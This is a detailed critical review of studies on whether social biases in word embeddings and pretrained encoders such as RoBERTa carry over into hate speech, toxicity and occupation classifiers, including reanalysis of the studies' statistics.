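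In Spanish, detectors identified hate against women fairly easily, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) in the high 80s, compared with the low 60s for hate against migrants. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues think the one positive correlation for migrants is probably noise, because they had fewer Spanish data points and most of these were close together.

They conclude that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. That follows from the data, but the experiment is a weaker test of the bias transfer hypothesis than it appears. The English WEAT lists compare men and women on career against family, mathematics against art, and science against art. It is hard to see why an association between women and family should affect how well a detector recognises insults. The Spanish lists use pleasant and unpleasant words, which are closer to hate speech, but the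 study has the least data for them.

### Stereotypes and errors across groups

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) traced stereotypes from individual annotators to a finished set of labels and then to classifiers trained on those labels. They used a model from social psychology in which stereotypes vary along two dimensions, warmth (how friendly and trustworthy a group seems) and competence (how capable it seems). The first version of the paper, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), tested only BERT, and two of its figure captions reverse the main result.

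For Study 1, on annotators, the researchers recruited 1,228 US adults and kept the 857 who passed checks on their understanding of hate speech. Participants rated the friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals, on an eight-point scale. The first three traits made up the warmth score, and intelligence was the only measure of competence. Participants then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven for each group, as hateful or not. The researchers had chosen posts on which earlier annotators disagreed.

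Each additional point of perceived competence was associated with 3% more hate labels on posts about the group, while warmth made no significant difference. Participants also disagreed more with each other about posts on groups they considered less competent. The paper reports that the odds of disagreement rose by 25% for each one-point decrease in competence, but its coefficient of −0.29 implies a 34% rise; 25% is the fall for each one-point increase. More seriously, the paper's formula for disagreement counts the participants who gave the *same* label. This is presumably an error in the write-up, but it appears in both versions of the paper, and if the analysis followed the formula, the finding would be reversed.

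The second study examined labels in the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts labelled by 18 trained psychology students, with at least three reading each post. This time the stereotypes came from GloVe embeddings trained on Wikipedia. A term's warmth score was its average cosine similarity to 184 words for warmth, and its competence score was the same average for 192 words for competence. "Man" had the highest competence score, 0.22, and "elder" had the highest warmth score, 0.19.

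Among the 5,535 posts that mentioned a group, annotators disagreed less when the group scored higher on either dimension. They also labelled fewer posts as hateful when the group scored higher on competence (p = 0.025). In the first study, by contrast, people gave more hate labels to posts about groups they considered competent. Davani and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The student annotators were mostly young, educated and liberal, and their training had taught them to look for attacks on marginalised groups. Gab users may also attack those groups more often, whereas the first study used the same number of posts for every group.

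In the third and last study, the researchers trained three classifiers on the corpus. Two were fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and the third was a support vector machine, an older method with no pretrained encoder. It represents each post by its word counts, with extra weight for rare words, and learns a boundary between the hateful and harmless posts. The researchers trained each classifier 100 times on a random 80% of the posts, tested it on the rest, and counted the errors for each group term.

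BERT's results varied widely between terms. The average false positive ratio was 0.58, but it was 0.03 for "Buddhist" and 1.00 for several terms, including "bisexual". False negatives, the hateful posts that a classifier misses, were less common, with an average ratio of 0.12. That ratio reached 0.49 for "homosexual" and was zero for several terms, including "Latino".

A Poisson regression, a standard method for analysing counts, then related the errors to the GloVe scores. Its coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient of −0.23 for competence means that each extra point multiplies the number of false positives by e^(−0.23), a fall of about 20%.

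| Classifier | False positives: competence | False positives: warmth | False negatives: competence | False negatives: warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.23 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| RoBERTa | −0.15 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Support vector machine | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.01 (not significant) |

All three classifiers made more false positives on posts about groups that are further from words for warmth and competence in GloVe. False negatives showed no consistent pattern across the classifiers, and RoBERTa was more likely to miss hateful posts about groups closer to the competence words.

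The size of the effect is hard to interpret. A "point" is presumably a standard deviation rather than a full unit of cosine similarity, because no term scores above 0.22. Davani and colleagues also divide the errors by all posts that mention a term, whereas the usual false positive rate divides by only the non-hateful ones. This probably did not create the result for false positives. Groups with high competence scores had fewer false positives even though fewer posts about them were labelled hateful, which left more harmless posts to flag by mistake. For false negatives, it could produce a misleading association, because a classifier has more chances to miss hate about a group that attracts more of it.

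The p-values, mostly below 0.001, make the result look more certain than it is. The 553,300 predictions for each classifier come from testing the same posts about 20 times each. The comparison is between group terms, and the paper's averages imply only about 66 of them. The predictions are also spread very unevenly across terms, with 16,155 for "white" and 13 for "non-binary". The classifiers performed poorly, with F1 scores of about 48% for BERT and RoBERTa and 35% for the support vector machine.

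### Bias from the encoder or from the labels

None of these classifiers used GloVe. The third study shows that stereotypes in Wikipedia text correlate with a classifier's errors, but nobody measured the associations inside BERT or RoBERTa. The errors could come from the encoder, which was trained on similar text, or from the labelled posts.

The support vector machine is the best evidence that the labelled posts are a source of the bias. It was trained only on the Gab Hate Corpus and still made more false positives about groups with low warmth and competence scores, so pretraining is not necessary for the pattern. The coefficients for competence are larger for BERT and RoBERTa, which might mean that pretraining adds to the effect, but the classifiers also differ in accuracy and in how they represent text.

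Davani and colleagues emphasise that annotators' own stereotypes can bias classifiers through the labels, but their evidence for this is mixed. The ordinary participants in the first study gave fewer hate labels to posts about groups they considered less competent, so a classifier that learned from such labels should flag posts about those groups less often. The trained students' labels lean in the direction that would explain the classifiers' errors, but a larger amount of genuine hate against the same groups would also explain them. The classifier would then learn to treat a group's name as a sign of hate, as happened with "gay" in the Wikipedia comments, even if every label were correct.

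The error counts can't resolve this question because they treat the same labels as correct. If annotators wrongly mark harmless posts about a group as hateful and the classifier copies those mistakes, its predictions count as correct, so the most direct effect of prejudiced annotation would not appear among the false positives.

### Why both studies can be right

Davani and colleagues compared each classifier's errors across groups. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept the groups the same and compared the gap in errors between them across embeddings.

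Suppose people online write with more hostility about bisexual people than about Buddhists. If that hostility appears in both GloVe's training text and the labelled posts, the GloVe scores will correlate with the errors of almost any classifier trained on those posts. But if the errors come from the labelled posts, moving "bisexual" closer to pleasant words in the embedding will do little to reduce them.

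### Matching the words to the task

Critics of the 2021 result have argued that WEAT and the error gaps often measured different biases. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with WEAT word lists taken from the test data. For coreference, they used the occupations in WinoBias and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her".

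Hate speech was harder because tweets don't come with ready-made word lists. Katô and Miyao looked for words that are unusually common in hateful tweets, using a score called pointwise mutual information:

score = log₂( the word's share of all words in hateful tweets ÷ its share of all words in all tweets )

For example, a word that makes up 0.2% of the words in hateful tweets and 0.05% of the words overall scores log₂ 4, or 2. The researchers ignored words that appeared in fewer than ten tweets, then chose by hand from the 40 highest-scoring words that remained. They found words typical of harmless tweets and of each group in a similar way. They also added a comparison between tweets that sound white and tweets that sound African American, as classified by a dialect model.

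The pair made 45 embeddings with different levels of bias, more than twice as many as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had for each experiment. The table gives the rank correlations between the matched WEAT scores and the performance gaps.

| Test | Word2vec, precision | Word2vec, recall | FastText, precision | FastText, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, ambiguous sentences | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
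| Coreference, sentences with a grammatical clue | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Hate speech, men and women | −0.11 | 0.33 | −0.14 | 0.21 |
| Hate speech, white-sounding and African American-sounding tweets | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

For coreference, the correlations lay between −0.22 and 0.11 with the original WEAT lists, so they did not reproduce the moderate correlation that the 2021 study had found for word2vec. With matched word lists, every correlation was above 0.8.

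Katô and Miyao obtained these high figures after altering each embedding with an expanded version of the same word lists they used to measure it. The correlation shows that moving "she" away from a set of occupations changes both the WEAT score and the result of a test on those occupations, but not that WEAT could rank unaltered embeddings by bias. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero left a gap of about 0.1 in F1.

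Even with matching, WEAT did not predict errors in hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that hate speech detection is a different kind of task from WinoBias. WinoBias tests which occupation a model links to a pronoun, which is almost what WEAT measures. A hate speech detector classifies a whole tweet, and a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful.

Associations in an embedding may still have a faint effect on hate speech detectors, though one far too weak to predict classifier bias. A detector should flag more tweets containing African American-sounding words if its embedding associates those words more closely with hateful ones. It will then catch more of the hateful tweets in that group, which raises recall, and flag more harmless ones, which lowers precision. Katô and Miyao measure each gap as the white figure minus the African American one, so the correlation should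 be positive for precision and negative for recall. Their gender lists are set up the other way round, so the signs should be reversed. They judge that the results do not match these expectations well because the correlations are small, but all eight hate speech correlations in the table have the expected sign. Only one (0.33) is statistically significant, and the eight are not independent, because precision and recall in the same system tend to move in opposite directions.

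### Scores that depend on the test data

Mismatched data can also hide a correlation even when the measure stays the same. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) studied RoBERTa classifiers that predict a person's occupation from a short biography. Their intrinsic measure, compression, indicates how easily another program can extract the person's gender from the classifier's internal vectors. Compression explained 57% of the variation in one measure of bias (r² = 0.567) when the vectors came from the biographies, but only 2.5% (r² = 0.025) when they came from WinoBias sentences.

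This supports intrinsic measures less than it seems to. The classifiers had already been trained on the task when they were measured, so even the strong correlation does not show that a classifier's bias can be predicted from the pretrained encoder. A developer who has biographies labelled by gender and occupation can also test the classifier on them directly. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues similarly argue that finding the one combination of word list, embedding and task in which WEAT works may take as much effort as testing the application.

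Extrinsic measures, especially those based on precision, are also sensitive to the choice of data. Orgad and Belinkov compared the precision gap for each occupation with the share of women in that occupation in the training data. For the same classifier, the correlation was 0.71 on the original test set and between −0.80 and −0.89 after they balanced the test set to include equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The corresponding correlations for gaps in true and false positive rates barely changed.

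Precision can differ between groups even when a classifier treats them identically, because it depends on how common the label is in each group. Over 90% of the nurses in the original data are women. Suppose that a classifier recognises 80% of nurses and wrongly labels 2% of everyone else as nurses, for both genders. In a test set with 90 female nurses, 10 male nurses and 1,000 other people of each gender, it correctly labels 72 women and 8 men and wrongly labels 20 of each. Precision is then 78% for women and 29% for men. Goldfarb-Tarrant et al. and Katô and Miyao both rely partly on precision, so some of their gaps may reflect how many hateful tweets each group attracts. That wouldn't by itself hide a correlation, since every embedding was tested on the same tweets, but it makes the gaps a poor measure of unequal treatment.

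### Pretrained encoders

Word embeddings are simpler than the encoders that replaced them, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected the connection to become less clear as models grew more complex. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) tested encoders directly. They applied three debiasing methods to each of seven models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, which gave 28 models including the originals.

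Their intrinsic measures use pairs of sentences such as "John completed his PhD in machine learning" and the same sentence about Mary. The score is

bias score = 100 × (pairs in which the model finds the stereotypical sentence more likely ÷ all pairs) − 50

so a model that prefers the stereotype in 60 pairs out of 100 scores 10, and one with no preference scores 0. The three versions differ in which words they use to judge how likely a sentence is. StereoSet Score uses the words that change ("John", "his"), CrowS-Pairs Score uses the words that stay the same, and AULA uses all of them, with more weight on those to which the model pays more attention.

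Kaneko and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on three tasks and measured gender bias in the results. The tasks were predicting occupations from biographies, rating how similar two sentences are, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The similarity task reveals bias if a model rates "A nurse is walking" as closer to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking". The table gives Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The figure before the slash uses an intrinsic score measured before fine-tuning, and the figure after it uses one measured afterwards.

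| Task | StereoSet Score | CrowS-Pairs Score | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from biography | −0.02 / 0.24 | −0.17 / −0.17 | −0.20 / 0.11 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.53 / 0.38 | −0.08 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.13 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.17 |

Before fine-tuning, only the correlations of 0.53 and 0.30 are statistically significant. A τ of 0.53 is useful, since the two measures rank about three in four pairs of models in the same order, but nobody could have known in advance which score would work for which task. For the biographies, the task most like a real decision about people, every score taken before fine-tuning has a correlation of zero or below. The effective sample is also smaller than 28, because the models are four versions each of seven originals. The mismatch objection may apply here too, since the sentence collections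 used for the intrinsic scores cover race and religion as well as gender.

The debiasing methods lowered all three intrinsic scores. Bias also fell in the similarity task, but it rose in the other two. Kaneko and colleagues argue that the models relearned bias from either the texts or the labels in the fine-tuning data. For example, a sentence about a nurse walking is neutral, but labeling it as implying that a woman is walking teaches a stereotype. The data for all three tasks contained more masculine than feminine words. The imbalance was smallest for the similarity task, where debiasing worked best, although three tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

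They also tracked two of the encoders through 5,500 steps of fine-tuning and saw bias increase in both the original and debiased versions. Some increase is inevitable because an untrained classifier makes mistakes about every group. The benefit of debiasing also shrank as fine-tuning went on, which is better evidence that the debiased encoders relearned bias.

None of these tasks involves hate speech. The 2022 comparison of 19 pretrained models did include hate speech and toxicity detection, and it also found weak correlations. According to Kaneko and colleagues, its researchers attributed this to differences in what the measures count as bias and which groups they cover, and to noise in the test data. Katô and Miyao object that none of the 19 models had been debiased, so their levels of bias may have varied too little for a correlation to show.

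A further obstacle is that intrinsic measures of the same encoder often disagree with each other. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, drew 20 random sets of ten occupations for each gender stereotype and checked whether different versions of a test ranked the sets in the same order. When they used the vector for BERT's opening marker, the rankings from the templates "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" had a slight negative correlation, even though the templates contain the same words. Results were more stable with the vector for the occupation word itself.

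Delobelle and colleagues also fine-tuned five language models on the biography task. Some intrinsic measures correlated strongly with bias in the results, while others barely did. But with only five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so this comparison can't show which measures work. In their abstract, the researchers recommend avoiding measures based on embeddings, but in their conclusion they suggest including one that seemed to correlate well with the biography task.

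### The same search in image models

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, extended the search to CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. Developers use CLIP as the visual part of larger systems, much as they use BERT as the base of a text classifier. The team chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, and connected each to the same language model to answer questions about images and write captions. They trained only the small network that connected CLIP to the language model.

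The study compared 28 pairs of bias measures, one from before this training and one from after it, covering gender, skin tone and ethnicity. None of the correlations was statistically significant, although one or two would normally pass the 5% threshold by chance. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin tone bias in the finished system, although ethnicity and skin tone are not quite the same. With only ten models, a rank correlation needs to be about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

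The team also found that a CLIP model's bias score depends on the data used to measure it, as with Orgad and Belinkov's classifiers. They sorted photographs of people into groups by content and measured the bias of 29 models on each group. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. Across the models, gender bias on sports pictures had no correlation with gender bias overall (−0.01), while for watermarked pictures the correlation was 0.59.

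Ramos and colleagues think bias failed to transfer because the finished systems became so alike. Each connecting network has to convert CLIP's output into vectors that the same frozen language model can use. The average similarity between the ten models' internal representations was already 0.940 before training and rose to 0.994 afterwards, and the variation between them shrank by more than 80%. If the systems are nearly identical, the remaining differences in their bias may be little more than noise. They call this a proof, but they did not test whether keeping the representations apart would let the original biases transfer. The explanation also depends on a shared, frozen language model, which a fine-tuned BERT classifier does not have.

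## Changing RoBERTa's negative associations before training a toxicity classifier

Steed and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa's associations cause a toxicity classifier's errors by changing the associations and training the classifier again. The groups RoBERTa associates with negative words are, to a moderate degree, the groups whose harmless mentions the classifier wrongly flags. Disrupting the associations before fine-tuning altered the errors much less than it altered the associations. But pretraining still mattered, because a pretrained classifier kept nearly the same pattern of errors even when the comments used to fine-tune it never mentioned the groups.

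### From fill-in words to flagged comments

The team first measured the associations using the fill-in-the-blank method from the Google study of disability. Each phrase combined a word such as "people", "friend" or "parent" with one of 50 identity terms covering gender, race, ethnicity, sexuality and religion. The team then used another version of RoBERTa, trained to detect sentiment in tweets, to rate how negative the words that filled the blanks were. Each term's association score was the average of these ratings.

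Steed and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa on just under 130,000 Wikipedia discussion comments, the collection in which Dixon and colleagues had traced false positives to the word "gay". For each term they calculated

false positive ratio = share of harmless comments naming the term that the classifier flags ÷ share of all harmless comments that it flags

If the classifier flags 12% of harmless comments containing "gay" and 4% of harmless comments overall, the ratio is 3. The equation in the paper instead counts false negatives, the toxic comments that the classifier lets through. This is presumably a misprint, since the surrounding text and Steed and colleagues' slides both describe harmless comments that the classifier censors.

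Across the 50 terms, the correlation between negative associations and false positives was 0.59, so the associations account for about a third of the variation in false positives (r² = 0.35). This is a much closer relationship than the Google data showed for types of disability, and an auditor could use it to decide which terms to test first. However, "gay" and "homosexual" are high on both measures and the false positive ratios are far from normally distributed, so a few extreme terms may explain much of the correlation.

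### Disrupting the encoder

Steed and colleagues disrupted RoBERTa's associations in two ways. In one version, they added random noise to the embedding matrix, which supplies a starting vector for each token. In the other, they replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones. They fine-tuned each version on the same comments and compared it with the original across the 50 terms.

| Version of RoBERTa | Accuracy | Correlation with the original associations | Correlation with the original false positives |
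|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform noise | 93.1% | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.4% | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| No pretraining | 67.4% | −0.21 | 0.64 |

Without pretraining, the association scores no longer resembled the original ones, but the classifier's errors still followed much the same pattern as before. The classifier must have learned much of that pattern from the labelled comments alone. Noise and the lack of pretraining lowered the median bias slightly, but the largest biases, including the one against "gay", did not shrink and may have grown.

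The researchers describe the classifier's bias as largely unaffected by these changes, which seems too strong for toxicity detection. A correlation of 0.64 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and the versions that lost more of the original associations also lost more of the original pattern of errors.

Falling accuracy could explain that trend just as well. The network without pretraining hardly worked as a filter. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021) points out that a program that called every comment harmless would be right about 92% of the time on a similar collection of news comments. If toxic comments are nearly as rare on Wikipedia, a classifier with 67.4% accuracy would be more accurate if it flagged nothing.

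It is hard to weaken a model's negative associations without also hurting its performance, because models that perform better tend to have stronger associations. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, compared 16 standard language models and found a correlation of 0.75 between stereotype scores and general performance. For CLIP, which matches images with captions, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 between bias and downstream performance.

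Noise also disturbs everything RoBERTa encodes about "gay" or "Muslim", including grammar and ordinary meaning as well as negative sentiment. A proper test of the bias transfer hypothesis would weaken only the negative associations. Steed and colleagues used a targeted method, SENTDEBIAS, but only on a different task.

### A targeted change in the biography task

That task was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The data contained over 400,000 biographies of people in 28 occupations. The intrinsic measure was how strongly RoBERTa associated each occupation with "she" rather than "he". The extrinsic measure was how often the classifier recognised the occupation in women's biographies, divided by how often it did so in men's (judging gender by the original pronouns). The two measures had a correlation of 0.43.

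Steed and colleagues used SENTDEBIAS to remove gender directions from RoBERTa's word vectors, with multipliers from −50 to 50, where 1 is the standard setting and negative numbers strengthen the association. The associations changed, but the classifier's errors hardly did. Even at 50, the gaps between men and women correlated at 0.96 with the original gaps. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one.

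Removing pretraining altogether made little difference either, with a correlation of 0.93. That comparison is fairer than the one for toxicity, because accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 80.4%. It agrees with the tests by Kaneko and colleagues, in which debiased encoders relearned gender bias during fine-tuning. The result is good evidence that the classifier gets its gender bias mainly from the biographies, but it doesn't show that the same is true of toxicity detection.

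### Associations compared with labels

If changing the associations does so little, something else has to explain why they correlate with the errors. Steed and colleagues suggest a common cause: the same prejudices run through both the pretraining text and the labelled comments. They tested this with a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant:

log(false positive ratio) = b₁ × negative sentiment + b₂ × toxic share + adjustments

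A term's toxic share is the proportion of comments mentioning it that annotators labelled toxic. The adjustments include those for how common the term is and for differences between models and between sentence templates.

In the main analysis, b₁ was 0.376, so an increase of 0.1 in negative sentiment, about one standard deviation, went with 3.7% more false positives. The other coefficient, b₂, was 0.626, so an increase of ten percentage points in the toxic share went with 6.3% more. Both are relative increases, so a false positive rate of 5% would rise to about 5.2% in the first case and 5.3% in the second. Steed and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data matter much more than the associations.

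That conclusion depends heavily on which models the regression includes.

| Models included | Negative sentiment (b₁) | Toxic share (b₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Original RoBERTa | 0.591 | 0.650 |
| Noise added | 0.255 | 0.556 |
| Comments scrubbed of identity terms | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| All pretrained versions together | 0.376 | 0.626 |
| No pretraining | 0.029 (not significant) | 0.425 |

The published percentages are calculated from all the pretrained versions together, and over half of that data comes from models with added noise. Noise makes the association scores less meaningful, which lowers b₁. For the original RoBERTa, the model a developer would use, the same calculation gives nearly equal percentages, 5.9% for negative sentiment and 6.5% for the toxic share. The units are also somewhat arbitrary, because the researchers compare one standard deviation of sentiment with ten percentage points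 of toxic share without reporting how much the toxic share usually varies.

A more basic problem for the common-cause explanation is that adding the toxic share to the regression barely changed the effect of negative sentiment in toxicity detection. If the labelled comments explained the link between associations and errors, that effect should have shrunk. The coefficient for sentiment was 0.569 before the toxic share was included, 0.568 afterwards and 0.591 with all the adjustments, so sentiment and the toxic share seem to contribute separately. In the biography task, by contrast, adding the share of women in each occupation turned a small positive coefficient (0.043) into a small negative one (−0.068).

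A second measure of the associations supports the researchers' account somewhat better. It compares how likely RoBERTa is to put an identity term in an insulting sentence versus a pleasant one. Its coefficient fell from 0.399 to 0.292 when the toxic share was added, and was no longer statistically significant.

The labelled comments still matter. Sentiment alone explains about 7% of the variation in the original model's data, and adding the toxic share raises this to 29%. The 7% is lower than the earlier figure of a third because the regression treats each sentence template separately, and a single template is noisier than the average. According to *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), toxicity classifiers still learn this kind of bias from their labels because hate speech often names the same groups.

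The standard errors are probably too small. The analysis of the original model that includes the toxic share has 315 rows, but these are apparently 45 terms repeated for seven templates, and each term has the same false positive rate in all seven rows.

### Training comments that never mention the group

If the labelled comments cause the bias, a developer should be able to remove it by editing them. Steed and colleagues tried this by scrubbing mentions of the identity terms before fine-tuning, first from only the toxic comments and then from all comments. The table shows how closely the resulting false positives matched those of the ordinary pretrained classifier.

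| Encoder | Mentions kept | Toxic mentions removed | All mentions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | −0.11 | 0.09 |

The pretrained classifier kept its pattern of errors even when no training comment mentioned the groups. This is the best evidence in the study that bias does transfer from pretraining. Steed and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had already learned from the web that people often use "gay" as an insult. Fine-tuning teaches the classifier that insults are toxic, so it treats "gay" as toxic too. Their classifier labelled the word "gay" as toxic even on its own.

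The 0.09 is less informative because a network that was never trained on text containing the word "gay", in pretraining or fine-tuning, could not have learned a prejudice about it. Its poor accuracy might also have obscured any pattern, although a network without pretraining still reached 0.64 when trained on all the comments.

The interventions seemed so ineffective because RoBERTa can learn much the same pattern of errors from either pretraining or the labelled comments, as the four corners of the table show. Removing one source leaves the other in place. An experiment that changes only the encoder will therefore underestimate the influence of pretraining, and one that changes only the comments will underestimate the influence of labels.

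The table doesn't show which property of the encoder causes the bias. It might be negative sentiment, or it might be that RoBERTa represents "gay" much as it represents common insults, regardless of how it would complete "gay people are".

The scrubbing results also make the regression less useful for deciding how to reduce bias. Removing every toxic mention of a term drastically changes its toxic share, yet the pretrained classifier's errors barely changed. Steed and colleagues acknowledge that the toxic share is only a proxy for how people use a term. In the biography task, balancing the numbers of men and women within each occupation was equally ineffective, with a correlation of 0.94.

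Correlation measures only the pattern of bias across terms, so a high correlation doesn't prove that the bias stayed as severe. If every term's excess shrank by half on the logarithmic scale, the correlation would still be 1. But the researchers' charts show no clear reduction for the pretrained model.

### The Wells Fargo study

Exact replication is difficult because Steed and colleagues were not allowed to release their training code. Their paper also gives the number of passes through the training data as three in one place and five in another. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) at Wells Fargo repeated most of the work with BERT and 25 identity terms in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*. They too found that disrupting the encoder had little effect on the classifier's bias, and that scrubbing identity terms from the toxicity data helped only when the model was not pretrained. They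 give most results as charts without numerical values, and they repeat the misprinted equation.

Baksi and colleagues' new contribution was to remove words from the biographies that can reveal a person's gender even without pronouns. They searched BERT's vectors for common words close to "he" and "she", deleted the top 75 from every biography and fine-tuned BERT again. The gap between men and women narrowed in every occupation. This explains why balancing the numbers, which left those words in place, had not worked.

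They also tried a gender direction computed from pairs of gendered words in word2vec. The average position of a biography's words along this direction identified the person's gender 96% of the time. Deleting the highest-scoring words narrowed the gaps about as much as the first method. The encoder's associations helped find words to delete, whether or not they had caused the bias.

The title claims more than this. Baksi and colleagues don't report how the deletions affected the classifier's accuracy, and they had no comparable success with toxicity. They say in the abstract that slight changes to the fine-tuning data have a significant effect on a pretrained model, but their rebalancing experiment had almost no effect.

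### Mitigation that survives another round of fine-tuning

The earlier paper *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) seems to contradict the result that changing the encoder has little effect on classifier bias. Jin and colleagues reduced bias in one classifier, reused its encoder for another task, and found that some of the reduction remained.

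They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a collection of hate speech with a penalty for relying on identity terms. The penalty depends on how much the prediction changes when a term is removed:

training loss = classification error + α × sum of (influence of each identity term)²

If a classifier scores "I am a Muslim" at 0.8 and the same sentence without its last word at 0.1, the word's influence is 0.7 and the penalty is 0.49 × α. Training therefore pushes the classifier to judge the sentence by its other words. Jin and colleagues then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the encoder on a different dataset without the penalty.

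The collections were the Gab Hate Corpus and posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The team tested the classifiers on 77,000 template sentences and on 25,000 sentences from the *New York Times* that mention a group and contain no hate. They also tested for bias against African American English. In that test they used an adversarial method, which trains the encoder so that a second classifier cannot detect the dialect from the encoder's vectors.

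In the table, lower numbers are better. The template figures are Dixon and colleagues' summed differences in false positive rates. "Plain transfer" means fine-tuning on the first collection without mitigation.

| Final task and test | Fine-tuned directly | Plain transfer | Transfer after mitigation | Mitigation on the final task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, templates | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
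| Stormfront, templates | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Gab, news sentences flagged | 27.9% | 33.3% | 24.7% | 18.8% |
| Stormfront, news sentences flagged | 26.9% | 23.0% | 18.8% | 16.3% |
| Toxic tweets, African American English flagged | 21.2% | 21.0% | 18.8% | 22.5% |

Transfer after mitigation beat direct fine-tuning in every row, but isolating the effect of the mitigation requires a comparison with plain transfer. On the templates, plain transfer alone produced roughly three quarters of the improvement, perhaps because the encoder had seen more hate speech. The remaining difference for Gab (14.0 against 12.2) is smaller than the variation between runs. The news sentences give clearer evidence that the mitigation helped.

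However, mitigation did not reduce bias on held-out Stormfront posts. When the task changed from classifying biographies to working out which noun a pronoun refers to, the mitigated encoder was less biased than one transferred without mitigation but more biased than one fine-tuned directly. Attempts to reduce several kinds of bias at once gave mixed results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a review, says upstream mitigation is known to reduce bias transfer, which is more confident than these results justify.

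To understand why the effect lasts, Jin and colleagues also tracked the influence of identity terms during the second round of fine-tuning, together with its gradient, which shows how much a small change in the weights would alter that influence. Both started low after mitigation and stayed low, so ordinary fine-tuning had little tendency to restore the classifier's reliance on those terms. Freezing the encoder to preserve the benefit lowered bias in one direction of transfer between Gab and Stormfront but mostly raised it in the other, and it made both classifiers less accurate.

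The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. Steed and colleagues disrupted word vectors or removed pretraining. Jin and colleagues trained the whole encoder not to rely on identity terms when detecting hate speech, then trained it on another hate speech task. Jin and colleagues didn't check whether RoBERTa's associations with those terms became less negative. Their result supports this kind of mitigation, but it doesn't show that a classifier's bias comes from negative associations in the pretrained model.

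### Groups named in a comment and groups who write it

The last row of Jin and colleagues' table concerns the people who write the posts, while the other rows concern the people mentioned in them. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that bias affecting writers and bias about the people mentioned are separate problems. They imagine a population in which southerners use "northern" as an insult and northerners never use the word. A sentiment classifier trained on this population's writing will associate "northern" with negativity. Removing that association makes the classifier worse at understanding southerners and doesn't help it understand northerners.

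The example depends on northerners not using the word for themselves. Some people do name their own group, in sentences like "I am a gay man", and a bad association can then lead directly to their comment being deleted. But Cabello and colleagues also studied widely used language models and found no correlation between association scores and performance gaps between groups of users. The false positive rate for comments that name a group is therefore a poor measure of how a filter treats that group's members.

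### Differences between random seeds

A single encoder can also produce classifiers with quite different levels of bias, because fine-tuning starts the new classification layer with random weights and presents the training examples in random order. A number called the seed determines the starting weights and the order. Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned 14 language models, with 12 million to 400 million weights, on two toxicity datasets and repeated the training with different seeds.

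They measured bias as the larger of two differences, in true positive rate and in false positive rate, between comments that mention a topic, such as religion, and comments that don't. Changing the seed moved this figure by up to 0.05 on news comments, but by 0.15 or more for several models on HateXplain, a smaller collection of social media posts. The bias of DeBERTa-large, a newer encoder than RoBERTa, ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 there, while its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and harmless posts) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80.

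An association score taken before fine-tuning is the same for every seed, so it cannot predict any of this variation. That limits how well such a score can answer the question of which encoder will produce the more biased classifier:

highest possible correlation = √(variance between encoders ÷ total variance)

If half of the variance in measured bias comes from the seed, even a perfect measure of each encoder's average tendency would correlate at only about 0.71 with single-run results. Averaging over several seeds raises this limit. Steed and colleagues averaged their randomised versions over ten trials, but they don't report how closely two ordinary RoBERTa classifiers with different seeds would match. Without that figure, it's hard to know whether the drop to 0.91 after uniform noise is larger than a change of seed alone would produce.

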